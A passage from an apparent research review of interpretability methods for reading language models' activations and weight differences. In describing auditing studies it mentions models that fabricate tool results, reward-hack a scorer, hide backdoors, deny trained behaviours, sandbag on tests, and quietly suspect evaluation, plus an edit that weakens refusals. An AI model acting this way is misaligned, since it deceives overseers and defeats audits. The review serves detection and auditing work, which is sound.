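Both models start as copies of the target, but an untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, so the researchers first train both on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads a passage and describes what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. After this stage, the models explain 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. Reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models, but it takes a lot of compute, and each description is about 500 tokens long.

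The descriptions helped researchers solve a problem in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before Claude wrote any, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected faulty training examples, and found some in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. Questions to an Activation Oracle probably wouldn't have led them to these examples, because nobody knew to ask about the user's native language.

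They also tested whether editing a description could change the model's output. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description of its activations at the line break mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. When they scaled this difference up enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and its most common endings were "mouse" and "house". This worked about half the time.

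In a second case, a hidden instruction showed that even numbers would earn a reward, and Claude gave even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference, Claude gave odd numbers much more often. Because the edit didn't contain the answer, this is better evidence than the couplet that the text had captured something Claude was using, not merely a word it was about to write. But Claude's behaviour in this set-up was fragile, and the researchers could not readily reproduce it through the public version of the model.

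### Accurate reconstructions and false descriptions

A low error shows that the reconstructor can use the text, but not that the text is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the measure compares vectors rather than claims. If the verbaliser wrote "rabbit" for every activation about tax, and the reconstructor learned to turn "rabbit" back into that activation, the error would be low but the description would mislead readers.

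Something like this happened in early runs without Claude's summaries, when some verbalisers began to write garbled text while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the finished systems for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so little of the information depends on the exact wording. These checks don't rule out a consistent misuse of words, since if a verbaliser used "rabbit" to mean tax, it would still mean tax after a paraphrase. The editing experiments are more reassuring, because replacing the rabbit with a mouse had the effect a person would expect.

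A verbaliser can also reduce the reconstruction error by quoting the input. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B on the last 12 tokens of the input text, with no description, and it explained 0.64 of the variance. The version of their full system that read the activations of the same 12 tokens explained about 0.8, and its descriptions repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text. Their standard version repeated only 2.8, so copying isn't inevitable. But a verbaliser could reach 0.64, which would look respectable for an autoencoder, by copying the text without describing how the model interpreted it.

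False statements are common too. For a passage about a Korean language event that offered Cornell gift cards, one of Bazzani and Mossing's verbalisers described a presentation at Berkeley and a club at Loyola Chicago. Such an error may barely affect the reconstruction, because activations for different American universities are presumably similar. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust general themes over details, and to give more weight to claims that recur at several tokens.

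These checks all concern claims about the input, which anyone can compare with the text. A claim that the model suspects a trick, for example, cannot be checked this way, and the researchers did not measure how often such claims are false.

Bazzani and Mossing tried to remove the false claims through training, using a judge model that rewarded verifiable true claims and penalised false ones. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague, and the Korean event was described as an "academic event or presentation announcement". Using it for fifty rounds at the end of training made the claims much more accurate and only slightly vaguer. They also found that longer training can make descriptions less useful. After the first 100 of 500 rounds, the descriptions became worse at naming the method behind a mathematical answer and the period in which a book was written,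 while the reconstructions kept improving.

### Descriptions compared with transcripts

The objection to LatentQA also applies to natural-language autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five tests they used to track training. Bazzani and Mossing therefore looked for facts that Qwen3-8B seems to pick up from a text but cannot reliably report, such as the author's native language or age group. They asked Qwen for these facts in 32 wordings, once with the text and once with only the verbaliser's descriptions of the activations at a few points in it. Qwen did better from the descriptions with almost every wording.

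A reader that only recovered the text could hardly have helped in this way. But this only partly answers Li and colleagues. The verbaliser was trained on summaries by a more capable Claude model, which may have taught it to detect things about authors that Qwen misses. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen. The natural control would be a similarly trained model that read the text instead of the activations.

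The researchers also gave Qwen clerical tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it made up a result without admitting it. Some descriptions of its activations as it made up the result contained phrases such as "mock license records". Only about 1 per cent of honest transcripts produced descriptions that suggested fabrication in this way.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for another unspoken state, the suspicion of being in a test. They used a verbaliser to describe the activations at 50 random tokens in each of Opus 4.6's responses, and flagged the response if any description indicated that Claude thought it was in an evaluation. This flagged 4 per cent of real coding sessions, but more than 5 per cent of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, Claude never voiced any suspicion. More realistic prompts tended to lower the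 rate. But some flagged descriptions refer to a benchmark's format, which the verbaliser might have recognised for itself. The researchers speculate that a verbaliser is less able to make such inferences because it sees one activation and not the whole text.

In the most practical test, an AI agent investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers. The model had learned about these flaws from documents describing a fictional Oxford study. An agent with an autoencoder could discover the cause of the model's behaviour without access to its training data, and the autoencoder's descriptions sometimes named the study. However, the verbaliser began as a copy of the same model, so it had also learned about the study. The activations may have contained the idea, or they may only have prompted the verbaliser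 to recall it. This difference may not matter to an auditor who wants to know what is in the model, but it matters if the description is supposed to explain a particular answer. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an autoencoder trained on an original model reconstructs activations from lightly fine-tuned versions almost as accurately, which would allow the same test with a verbaliser that had never learned about the study.

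The results are weakest when descriptions have to predict behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, a judge model used the description to decide whether the mark was responsible. After the first 100 rounds of training, neither further training nor any of their improvements to the method made the judge more accurate. They also cite *Would this change your answer?*, which found that several methods of reading activations, including natural-language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. One possible reason is that a model's activations contain little information about what it would have done with a different prompt.

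### Inputs that nobody tries

All of these methods, from SelfIE onwards, need an input on which the behaviour shows, so even a model that read activations perfectly could miss a backdoor if nobody had tried its trigger. This is the main criticism Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) make in *Weight Oracles*. They instead trained a language model to read raw weights without giving the target model any input.

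The choice of layer may also matter. In the investigation of the altered Haiku model, descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle mentioned the flaws in the scoring system, but those from autoencoders trained two-thirds of the way through the model did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also say that describing every token becomes impractical once a transcript exceeds about 10,000 tokens. In one evaluation, which tested whether Claude would resort to blackmail, they sampled 50 tokens and found suspicion less often than Claude expressed it in writing.

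## 2025 and 2026: training a model to explain its own computations

The readers in the previous section learned mainly from questions about text, such as what an instruction asked for or which words come next. A model can also learn from questions about how it works, if another method supplies the answers. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to reproduce answers from three existing interpretability methods. (This is not the Li whose group tested LatentQA.) They mainly wanted to know whether, after the same training, a model explains itself better than another model explains it.

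"Itself" needs a qualification. Fine-tuning changes the reader but not the target, so the reader learns to explain the model it used to be.

### Features, activations and hints

Some questions were about what a feature responds to. The main target was Llama-3.1-8B, and the features came from published sparse autoencoders with about 131,000 features per layer. The researchers used descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, as the correct answers. Language models had written these descriptions after seeing text that activates each feature. The reader received a feature's vector in place of a word and learned to write the description.

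The researchers tested the readers on 1,550 other features. GPT-4.1-mini rated how closely each description matched Neuronpedia's, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and a simulator scored how well the description predicted activations, as in OpenAI's work on neurons. The trained Llama outperformed both an untrained copy and a method that reused the description of the most similar training feature. With 1,024 training features per layer, 0.8 per cent of the full set, it reached between 71 and 89 per cent of its final scores, while Qwen3-8B, trained to explain the same Llama features, reached between 24 and 66 per cent of its own. Qwen3-8B's final scores were also lower than Llama's.

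The researchers also asked the reader to predict what would happen if they replaced an activation. For example, Llama reads "Paris is the capital of", followed by a list of possible answers. The researchers then run it again, but at "Paris" they insert activations from a run on "Rome is the capital of", across a block of eight layers. If the output changes from "France" to "Italy", then "Italy" is the correct answer, and no language model had to write it. The reader sees the Paris prompt, the inserted activation and its location, and must say whether the output would change and what it would be. The Llama dataset had about 13,500 training examples and 5,600 test examples.

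The remaining questions came from hint experiments like those described earlier. The researchers added a line such as "Hint: The answer is B" to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard exam-style test, and trained the reader to predict what the target would answer without the hint. They used 12,642 questions for training and 1,395 for testing. In the test set, removing the hint changed Qwen's answer 67 per cent of the time, but before training Qwen predicted a change only 8.6 per cent of the time.

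The table shows how often readers got both the change and the resulting output right. The other model is Llama when the target is Qwen, and Qwen when the target is Llama.

| Question and target | Target explains itself | Other model explains it | Target without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced activation, Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Replaced activation, Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 41.7% | 3.2% |
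| Removed hint, Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Removed hint, Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | 56.7% | 8.1% |

So training helps a lot, and each model explains itself better than the other model does, by 7 to 25 percentage points. But much of this advantage lies in naming the new output. On the simpler question of whether the output would change at all, Llama led Qwen by only 2 to 3 points in explaining Llama. (These scores are F1, which penalises both missed changes and false predictions of change.)

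### Access or compatibility

These results could mean that a model has access to its own state. They could also mean that a model interprets activations best when they are in a format it already uses, and a copy of the target model uses the same format. The results on features mostly support the second explanation.

A model's advantage in explaining itself shrinks or reverses when it is compared with close relatives. When the target was Llama-3.1-8B, its earlier version Llama-3-8B was among the best readers, well ahead of Qwen3-8B and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. Li and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Gemma-2-9B as the target. Gemma's descriptions of its own features scored 43.5 per cent with the judge, while those from a version of Gemma trained to follow instructions scored 57.1 per cent. Llama scored 34.5 per cent, hardly better than the 33.1 per cent from reusing the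 nearest feature's description. The instruction-trained version's higher score suggests that access to one's own state is not decisive.

Readers also did better when their activations on the same text were more like the target's. By one measure, similarity to Llama-3.1-8B was 97 per cent for Llama-3-8B, 21 per cent for the 70-billion-weight Llama and about zero for Qwen. For the 70-billion-weight reader, the researchers trained the conversion between its activations and the target's in advance. This raised its scores 2.7-fold on complete activations and by 14 per cent on features, although it gained no access to the target's state.

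A copy of Llama with the entries of every activation in a different order, and its weights rearranged to match, would behave identically to Llama. But it would probably be poor at reading Llama's activations until it learned how to convert between the two orders.

Compatibility explains less about the hints, because the reader receives no activations from the target. As in the earlier self-prediction tests, a model may just be working out its own answer. Qwen only has to ignore the hint and answer the question, while Llama has to learn which questions Qwen gets wrong.

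Something similar may be happening with the replaced activations. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen to explain itself without seeing the inserted activation, its score fell only from 64.0 to 59.9 per cent, above the 54.1 per cent that Llama got when explaining Qwen with the activation. Llama scored 45.2 per cent when explaining itself without the activation, and Qwen scored 41.7 per cent when explaining Llama with it. Most of the advantage of self-explanation on this task therefore doesn't come from reading the activation. The explaining model may be using information it has about its own answers to such prompts, and guessing the rest from the list of options.

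*Can LLMs Introspect?* adds that privileged access alone would not amount to introspection. A model also uses its internal states to judge whether a review is positive, but nobody takes that as evidence that the model is examining itself.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that a model usually reads a target model's activations better when it starts as a copy of the target. An auditor should therefore probably start with a copy, even if the advantage comes only from compatibility between the two models.

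### How much the training has to teach

The reader may not need much new ability. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, left the language model unchanged and trained only a small step that converts an activation h before inserting it into the prompt:

f(h) = αh + b

Here α is a single number and b is a list of numbers as long as the activation h, which makes 4,097 trainable numbers for Llama-3.1-8B. If h is (3, 1), α is 2 and b is (0, 5), the model receives (6, 7). Because b is the same for every activation, it can't carry information about any particular one, yet it accounted for about 85 per cent of the improvement from training. Adding b seems mainly to put the activation into a form the model can already interpret.

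The simple conversion also transferred better than a more flexible one. Pepper and colleagues trained a full matrix in place of α on descriptions of Wikipedia topics, and the matrix named 93.7 per cent of new topics correctly, compared with 79.4 per cent for the simple version. But on sparse autoencoder features, which neither version was trained on, text written to match the simple version's descriptions activated the feature 39 to 47 per cent of the time, compared with 22 to 32 per cent for the matrix.

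### Reporting instilled preferences

In all of these experiments the reader either received an activation or could work out its own answer. Plunkett and colleagues removed both possibilities by asking models about preferences that they had instilled themselves. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. "Macbeth", for instance, always chose between two condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each attribute they drew a random number between −100 and 100 for how much the character cared about it. (These numbers are preference weights, not weights of the network.) The character picks the option with the higher total of

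preference weight × value of the attribute

added over the five attributes. With just two attributes, suppose that Macbeth gives ceiling height 80 and floor area −40. A condo with values of 0.5 and 1.0 scores 40 − 40 = 0, and one with 0.2 and 0.1 scores 16 − 4 = 12, so he takes the second.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in all, without showing them the preference weights behind those choices. They then had each model make new choices and used regression to estimate the weights it was using. The estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the fine-tuning had worked. In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model how heavily it was weighing each attribute, without letting it first make a choice that it could inspect.

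| Correlation between reported and estimated preference weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After training on accurate reports about other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

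Common sense can't explain the result in the first row, since a model that guessed that people like high ceilings would be right no more often than wrong. The last two rows test transfer to 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean. The researchers had not instilled preferences for these characters, so the models relied on what they already assumed about them. Training on reports about instilled preferences made reports about these existing preferences much more accurate. For comparison, the highest correlation found when people report their own preference weights is about 0.80.

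These are among the best results for trained self-explanation, but they don't establish how the models do it. Plunkett and colleagues say that they did not test for introspection, and that fine-tuning on the choices may also have taught the models to describe themselves accurately without introspecting. They also didn't train a second model on the same choices and ask it to report on the first, so the experiment can't measure privileged access. And the training transferred to explaining other choices between two options with five attributes, which is very different from explaining how a model writes code or adds two numbers.

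### Disagreement in 2026

*Would this change your answer?* (August 2026) is the most direct challenge to the self-explanation advantage. It uses the same two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, but replaces planted hints with odd behaviour found in ordinary conversations. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When an AI investigator renamed the parameters to a and b, the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had caused it. Thousands of such experiments provide true and false claims of the form "this edit would change this behaviour".

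Karvonen and his co-authors at Anthropic trained each model on 23,944 claims about itself, and trained the other model on the same claims. Both times, the other model did as well as the target, the model the claims were about. They are unsure why this differs from the result of Li and colleagues. Privileged access may be fragile. Or a model may have to learn the target's general habits before any private information can help, and learning those habits takes more examples when the behaviour is varied. A third possibility, which fits the argument about hints above, is that the task is harder. A model can easily work out its own answer to a multiple-choice question, but it is much harder to work out how an entire response would change after an edit when the model can give only a single "yes" or "no".

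Other results are mixed. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) finds that a model has no consistent advantage in explaining itself, and that the reader's general capability matters at least as much. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a finding that models predict their own sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random their output is) no better than they predict another model's.

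*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that models with no special training do have an advantage in explaining their own answers. It compares a model's explanation of its answer with one written by a second model, from a different family, that gave the same answer. A third model uses each explanation to predict the first model's behaviour. The first model's own explanations were consistently more useful, even when the second model was stronger. However, the second model had not been trained on the first model's behaviour. An explanation can also reveal a model's usual habits without reporting what happened in a particular case.

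These studies suggest that training matters more than self-access. Training on claims about edits clearly worked. The untrained Qwen3-8B always said yes when asked whether its verdict on a moral dilemma would change without the user's stated opinion. After training, it said yes in 82 per cent of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9 per cent of those where it hadn't, although none of its training targeted such hints. Claude Opus 4.8, reading the same transcripts without any special training, said yes in 67 and 12 per cent of these cases, respectively. In the broader tests, the trained models matched Opus but did not clearly beat it.

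### Errors in the answers

A model that learns from existing interpretability methods also learns their mistakes. Li and colleagues examined 100 feature descriptions that the judge had scored at zero, and attributed about 27 per cent to mistakes by the reader alone. In about 44 per cent the Neuronpedia label was vague or wrong, in 11 per cent the judge was wrong, and in 18 per cent the feature was active too rarely to describe easily. One feature responded to phrases like "rather than", but its label was about technical and computational terms. The reader correctly described it as a feature for comparisons and contrasts, but the description scored zero.

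As this example shows, a reader can be more accurate than the labels it was trained on. If the errors are scattered, only the correct labels form a pattern the reader can learn. Guo, Ruis and colleagues, in *Introspective Coupling* (2026), measured how much error such training tolerates. They trained Qwen3-8B to explain the effect of hints. At every step, a fixed share of the labels agreed with the model's current behaviour and the rest were wrong at random. With at least 70 per cent agreement, the explanations followed the model's current behaviour more closely than its original behaviour. At 60 per cent or less, they stopped matching either. Guo and colleagues also found that models trained to explain the predictions of a similar model often described themselves more accurately than they described that model.

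Systematic errors in the training labels are more dangerous than random ones, because the reader model can learn them as easily as the truth. Automatic labels are often too broad and rarely cover a feature's effect on the output, so a reader trained on them will probably produce descriptions with the same faults. The usual scores may not reveal these faults. Li and colleagues found that their reader's descriptions beat the Neuronpedia labels on the simulator's score, but they had trained both the reader and the simulator on Neuronpedia labels.

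Pepper and colleagues also report that their descriptions beat the original labels, but on only one of two measures. In a 70-billion-weight Llama, text written from the descriptions activated the right feature 70 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for text written from the labels. When the task was to recognise which existing passages activate a feature, their best result with the smaller Llama tied with the labels at 0.722. Some of the gain came from having several attempts. With one set of features from the smaller Llama, adding five paraphrases of each label raised the labels' score from 50.8 to 56.1 per cent, compared with 59.2 for the trained descriptions.

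### Questions nobody can check

Answers from experiments avoid most labelling errors, because the output either changes or it doesn't. But anyone who can run the experiment doesn't need to ask the model. The model's explanation would be most valuable when no experiment is available, for example when a developer wants to know whether a model behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. *Would this change your answer?* defends using checkable questions as a proxy for these cases. Failing the checkable questions is a bad sign, and passing them justifies some extra trust in the model's answers to uncheckable ones, to the extent that the two kinds are similar.

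Some evidence suggests that training a model to answer one kind of checkable question about itself can improve its answers to others. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models trained to name the single word that mattered most to an answer also became more faithful when allowed to name several. MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* distinguishes descriptions of behaviour from descriptions of mechanisms such as features and circuits, and nearly all the evidence of transfer concerns behaviour. A model that correctly predicts the effect of removing a hint may still be unable to say which of its layers used the hint.

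Even for behaviour, free-form explanations are much less reliable than yes-or-no predictions. Karvonen and his co-authors also trained models on full explanations of why a behaviour occurred. A 397-billion-weight Qwen improved from 59 to 68 per cent at identifying whether a hint had caused its answer, but the 8-billion-weight Qwen did not improve. The explanations helped weak models predict behaviour on new cases but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims about what would have happened under other conditions, and these claims were often wrong. The researchers could tell that the claims were wrong only because they had run the experiments under those conditions.

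## 2025 and 2026: describing in words what fine-tuning changed

The models in the previous section learned to explain single features or answers. After fine-tuning a model, researchers can also try to explain the weight difference, which is the fine-tuned weights minus the original ones. It contains exactly what fine-tuning changed. If a weight goes from 0.50 to 0.53, its difference is 0.03.

A weight difference is easier to interpret than a whole network, partly because an adapter can store it compactly. Researchers also know the starting point, so they can build the reader from the original model. Most importantly, they can create examples with known answers, as they can with compiled networks. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) do this in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* by choosing a description first, then fine-tuning a model to fit it.

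### One adapter for many changed models

Their method is called Diff Interpretation Tuning. To make one training example, the researchers choose a topic such as Harry Potter, have a language model answer questions as a fan of it, and fine-tune the original model on the answers. They repeat this for thousands of topics. Then they train one more adapter, the reporting adapter, on all the changed models together. At each step they attach it to a changed model, ask "What topic have you been trained on?", and adjust only the reporting adapter to make the right answer more likely. If W stands for the original weights, D for one model's weight difference and A for the reporting adapter, training minimises

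average of −log P(right answer | question, W + D + A)

The average covers all the changed models. A is the same for every model and the question gives no clue to the topic, so even if the reporting adapter memorised a list of topics, something in D would still have to select the right one. This avoids the objection to LatentQA that a reader could get its answers from the input text.

In the first test, each of 4,760 fine-tuned models had a topic that it brought up only when the prompt began with a secret code. For example, one model mentioned the NBA when asked whether language models are smart, but only if the prompt began with "Your SEP code is 432". The team trained the reporting adapter on 4,660 of these models and tested it on the other 100, without giving it the codes. In the second test, each model had learned to write news stories based on a single headline without ever seeing that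 headline, and the reporting adapter had to state the headline. A judge model scored every answer from 1 to 5.

| What the reporting adapter trained on | Hidden topics, Qwen3-4B | Hidden topics, Gemma3-4B | Headlines, Qwen3-4B | Headlines, Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden topics | 4.76 | 4.82 | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| Headlines | 1.22 | 1.16 | 4.22 | 4.56 |
| No reporting adapter | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

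On hidden topics, the reporting adapter did about as well as a second model, o4-mini, that read the changed model's replies to 20 questions containing the secret code. When the questions lacked the code, o4-mini scored 1.38 for Qwen3-4B. The adapter scored 4.58 on a type of trigger absent from its training, an invisible character at a random place in the prompt. The adapter has an advantage over methods that read activations, because those methods need an input that triggers the behaviour.

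But the table also shows that an adapter trained for one task was useless for the other. When the researchers trained an adapter to report the secret codes instead of the topics, it got 0 out of 100 right in each of five models. Goel and colleagues compare this to a program that prints "yes" only if a scrambled version of its input matches a stored value. Anyone who reads the program can see that it can print "yes", but can't easily work out which input would make it do so.

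They also suggest that the model may only need to trigger a variant of its hidden behaviour to name a hidden topic. In that case, it would output "Harry Potter" because it tends to produce text about Harry Potter, much as Lindsey's imagined model outputs "love". The report would be useful to an auditor, but it wouldn't be introspection. Goel and colleagues leave open whether the adapter mainly interprets weights or activations.

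### More behaviours, and models trained to deny them

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the method to Llama-3.3-70B and to several kinds of behaviour, including backdoors, harmful role-play and rare quirks such as making up the time of day. They also added a second stage of training, in which the adapter described models it had not trained on and a judge scored the descriptions. Direct preference optimisation then made accurate descriptions more likely than invented ones.

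Their hardest test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models that each have one of 14 worrying behaviours, such as subtly promoting Russia's interests, and have learned not to admit it. An AI investigator with access to the adapter identified the behaviour 59 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the next-best tool and 44 per cent for the best existing tool that looks inside the model. The investigator makes ten guesses about each model and succeeds if any is right, so these figures are a poor measure of how often a single report is true.

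False reports are the main weakness. When a model has none of the behaviours from the adapter's training, the adapter tends to report one of them anyway. For example, it described two models that deliberately underperform on tests as doing something like this in 33.0 per cent of responses, but it said the same in 15.8 per cent of responses from AuditBench models that don't. The adapter's training data also affects what it finds. When the researchers added harmless role-playing models to the training set, reports of the right behaviour in one group of AuditBench models fell from 40.5 to 25.6 per cent. They suspect that the adapter had learned to expect harmless behaviour. An auditor who has only the report can't easily tell these prior-driven answers from real findings.

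Among Qwen3 models, accuracy on new behaviours of familiar kinds rose with model size, from 37.7 per cent with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3 per cent with 14 billion. In the 14-billion-weight model, training on seven kinds of behaviour instead of one raised accuracy from 20.5 to 64.4 per cent. On AuditBench, however, the same model reached only 10.0 per cent with five kinds, and adding more kinds didn't help.

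A much smaller adapter, with rank 1 and in only one layer, achieved 68.9 per cent of the full adapter's performance. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapter mostly draws out information that the model could already access. This fits Pepper and colleagues' finding that a single added vector accounts for most of the benefit of training.

Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, identified another problem, which is that a reporting adapter can quickly memorise the models it trains on. Within 300 steps its training loss was close to zero, and its performance on AuditBench soon peaked and then declined slightly. Their remedy is to make extra training models by averaging the weights of two existing ones:

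new weight = λ × (weight in model 1) + (1 − λ) × (weight in model 2)

If the weights are 0.4 and 0.8 and λ is 0.25, the new weight is 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. Averaging needs no further fine-tuning. An averaged model tends to show both behaviours to some degree, so the adapter learns to give a combined description. When three-quarters of the training examples were averaged models, the rate of correct reports on AuditBench rose by 4.7 percentage points.

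Boëlle and colleagues also tested adapters on models fine-tuned for ordinary language tasks such as translation. When all the fine-tuned models had rank-1 adapters, averaging raised the score from 3.95 to 4.24 out of 5. But the descriptions of all 90 test tasks had appeared in training, so this experiment tests only whether the adapter can recognise a known task in a new model.

### Adding the update to a separate reader

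The *Imprint Reader* of September 2026 appears to reverse this design. Chen and colleagues trained a full copy of Qwen3-14B as a reader. They add a weight difference to the reader's weights, ask it what has changed, and then remove the difference.

The arithmetic is the same for both methods, however. Suppose a weight is 2.0 in the original model, fine-tuning adds 0.3, and training to report changes subtracts 0.1. The weight that produces the answer is 2.2, whether the researchers attach a reporting adapter to the changed model or add the change to a trained reader. Either way, the changed weights help produce the report. The more important differences are that Chen and colleagues trained all the reader's weights and included empty and random updates, for which the right answer is that there is nothing to report.

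They also set a harder task, asking only for a summary of what had changed, without mentioning the subject. Their training set had 8,592 updates that each taught the model one fact and 8,592 that each taught it one behaviour. They kept a fact only if the original model couldn't answer questions about it and the fine-tuned one could, so failed fine-tuning can't explain a failed report.

On new updates, the reader correctly described 2 per cent of the facts and 16 per cent of the behaviours at least once in 100 attempts. These figures are low, and the reader is even less useful in practice, because a user who didn't know the answer couldn't tell which of the 100 descriptions to believe. Some descriptions got the main content right but a detail wrong.

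There is better evidence that the reader uses the update at all. Chen and colleagues measured the probability the reader assigned to the correct description with the matching update and with another of the same type. Each token was on average about 13 per cent more probable with the matching update.

### From a description to an edit

Even if a reader rarely produces the right description, it can estimate how well a given description fits. Chen and colleagues use this to change a model's behaviour, in a method called MetaEdit. They write a sentence such as a claim to have learned to refuse harmful requests, and calculate how each of the reader's weights would have to change to make that sentence more likely. Since the reader started as a copy of Qwen3-14B, they can apply the result to the original model:

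new weights = old weights − α × gradient

The gradient shows how much the sentence's loss would rise as each weight increases, and α sets the step size. For example, with weights (0.5, −0.2), gradient (0.1, −0.3) and α = 0.1, the new weights are (0.49, −0.17). The researchers change only selected rows of the weight matrices.

In the experiment on refusals, they used the gradients to choose 0.5 per cent of the eligible rows and set those rows to zero. The original model refused 57.9 per cent of harmful requests. Zeroing rows chosen for a sentence about maintaining safety raised this to 64.1 per cent, while zeroing rows chosen for a sentence about relaxing safety lowered it to 55.4 per cent. Gradients from an ordinary Qwen3-14B did not separate the two goals in this way, so training the reader had made a difference.

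The other results are less clear. On a benchmark of tool use, MetaEdit raised the overall score from 41.69 to 44.60 per cent, but a vague statement that the model had learned to do the task better raised it to 43.68. So most of the gain didn't depend on describing any particular behaviour. In mathematics, the edited model went back over its earlier steps about twice as often, but solved only one more problem out of 500. The main comparisons for tool use and mathematics leave out edits based on an untrained reader, so they don't show how much the reader's training contributed.

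### Readers that never run the changed model

A different design gives the weight difference to the reader as input, like text, and never adds it to any model's weights. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) predicts an adapter's properties after converting all equivalent pairs of thin matrices to one standard form. *Watch the Weights* also works from a standard decomposition. It uses the strongest directions in a weight difference to monitor fine-tuned models, without needing data similar to their training data.

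*LoRAcles* (2026) describes language models that read adapters in this way and answer questions about them. To make training data, the researchers fine-tuned adapters on small sets of ordinary documents, then generated questions about the documents. Because nobody had to invent behaviours, they could train on up to 100,000 adapters, and results improved steadily as they used more. They report the best performance so far on AuditBench and the first useful results at describing triggers that depend on meaning. Such triggers are probably easier to describe than the three random digits that Goel and colleagues could not recover.

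The documentation for one such model, *LoRAcle*, describes how it turns weights into input. Any weight difference is a sum of simple parts, each of which detects one direction in the activations and adds another. If a part detects a = (1, 0) and adds b = (0, 2), then for the activations (3, 5) it computes 3 × 1 + 5 × 0 = 3 and adds 3 × (0, 2) = (0, 6). LoRAcle keeps the 16 strongest directions for each of seven kinds of weight matrix in each of 48 layers, which makes 5,376 vectors. These are the same size as the model's activations, so LoRAcle can receive them at placeholders in its prompt, as an Activation Oracle receives activations.

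On 181 adapters the reader had not seen, each token of the right answer was about 2.4 times as probable when the reader received the matching vectors as when it received another adapter's. Vectors from another adapter also gave worse results than random ones, so the reader was relying on the vectors it received. It tends to get the subject right but can attach a fact to the wrong name.

Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) had much less success in *From LoRA to Language*. They tried to recover "skills", short documents with instructions for a model on how to do a type of task, from adapters that stored them. They trained an encoder to turn an adapter's weights into a prompt for a model that writes the document. The encoder contributed about one bit of information per 1,000 tokens, compared with over 1,200 in the *LoRAcle* test, although both readers were trained on similar numbers of adapters.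 One likely reason is that *LoRAcle* supplies vectors in a form the language model already uses. Another is that the model writing the document also received keywords and similar instructions, which a separate method chose using the same weights, so the encoder had less to add.

Identifying an adapter was easier than describing it. A separate encoder picked the right document for all 37 test skills from 237 candidates. Describing an adapter is hard partly because adapters for different skills are mostly alike. Only 11.6 per cent of their energy (the sum of the squared weight changes) was specific to one skill.

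Running the adapter worked much better. Swadha and colleagues attached each skill's adapter to the original model and trained a small writing adapter on top, as in Diff Interpretation Tuning but with a longer answer. The writing adapter recovered 39 to 44 per cent of a skill's main instructions, but under 2 per cent when they swapped in another skill's adapter. However, these skill adapters came from a system trained to store the documents. When a skill adapter had learned only from answers that followed a document, the writing adapters recovered 1 to 2 per cent of the instructions. That skill adapter still gave the model about half the benefit of having the document, so it had learned behaviour that the writing adapters could not describe.

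For adapters of this kind, the team had an AI agent run the original and changed models side by side and write instructions based on the differences. In a text-based household game, these instructions raised the original model's success rate from 25 to 58 per cent. Instructions from an agent that had studied the wrong adapter raised it to 52 per cent, so most of the advice was common sense. The adapter mattered more when the researchers trained two adapters to have pointless habits that nobody could have guessed, such as checking the inventory just before winning. The agent described the right habit in 10 of 12 sessions.

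### Several changes at once, and hidden changes
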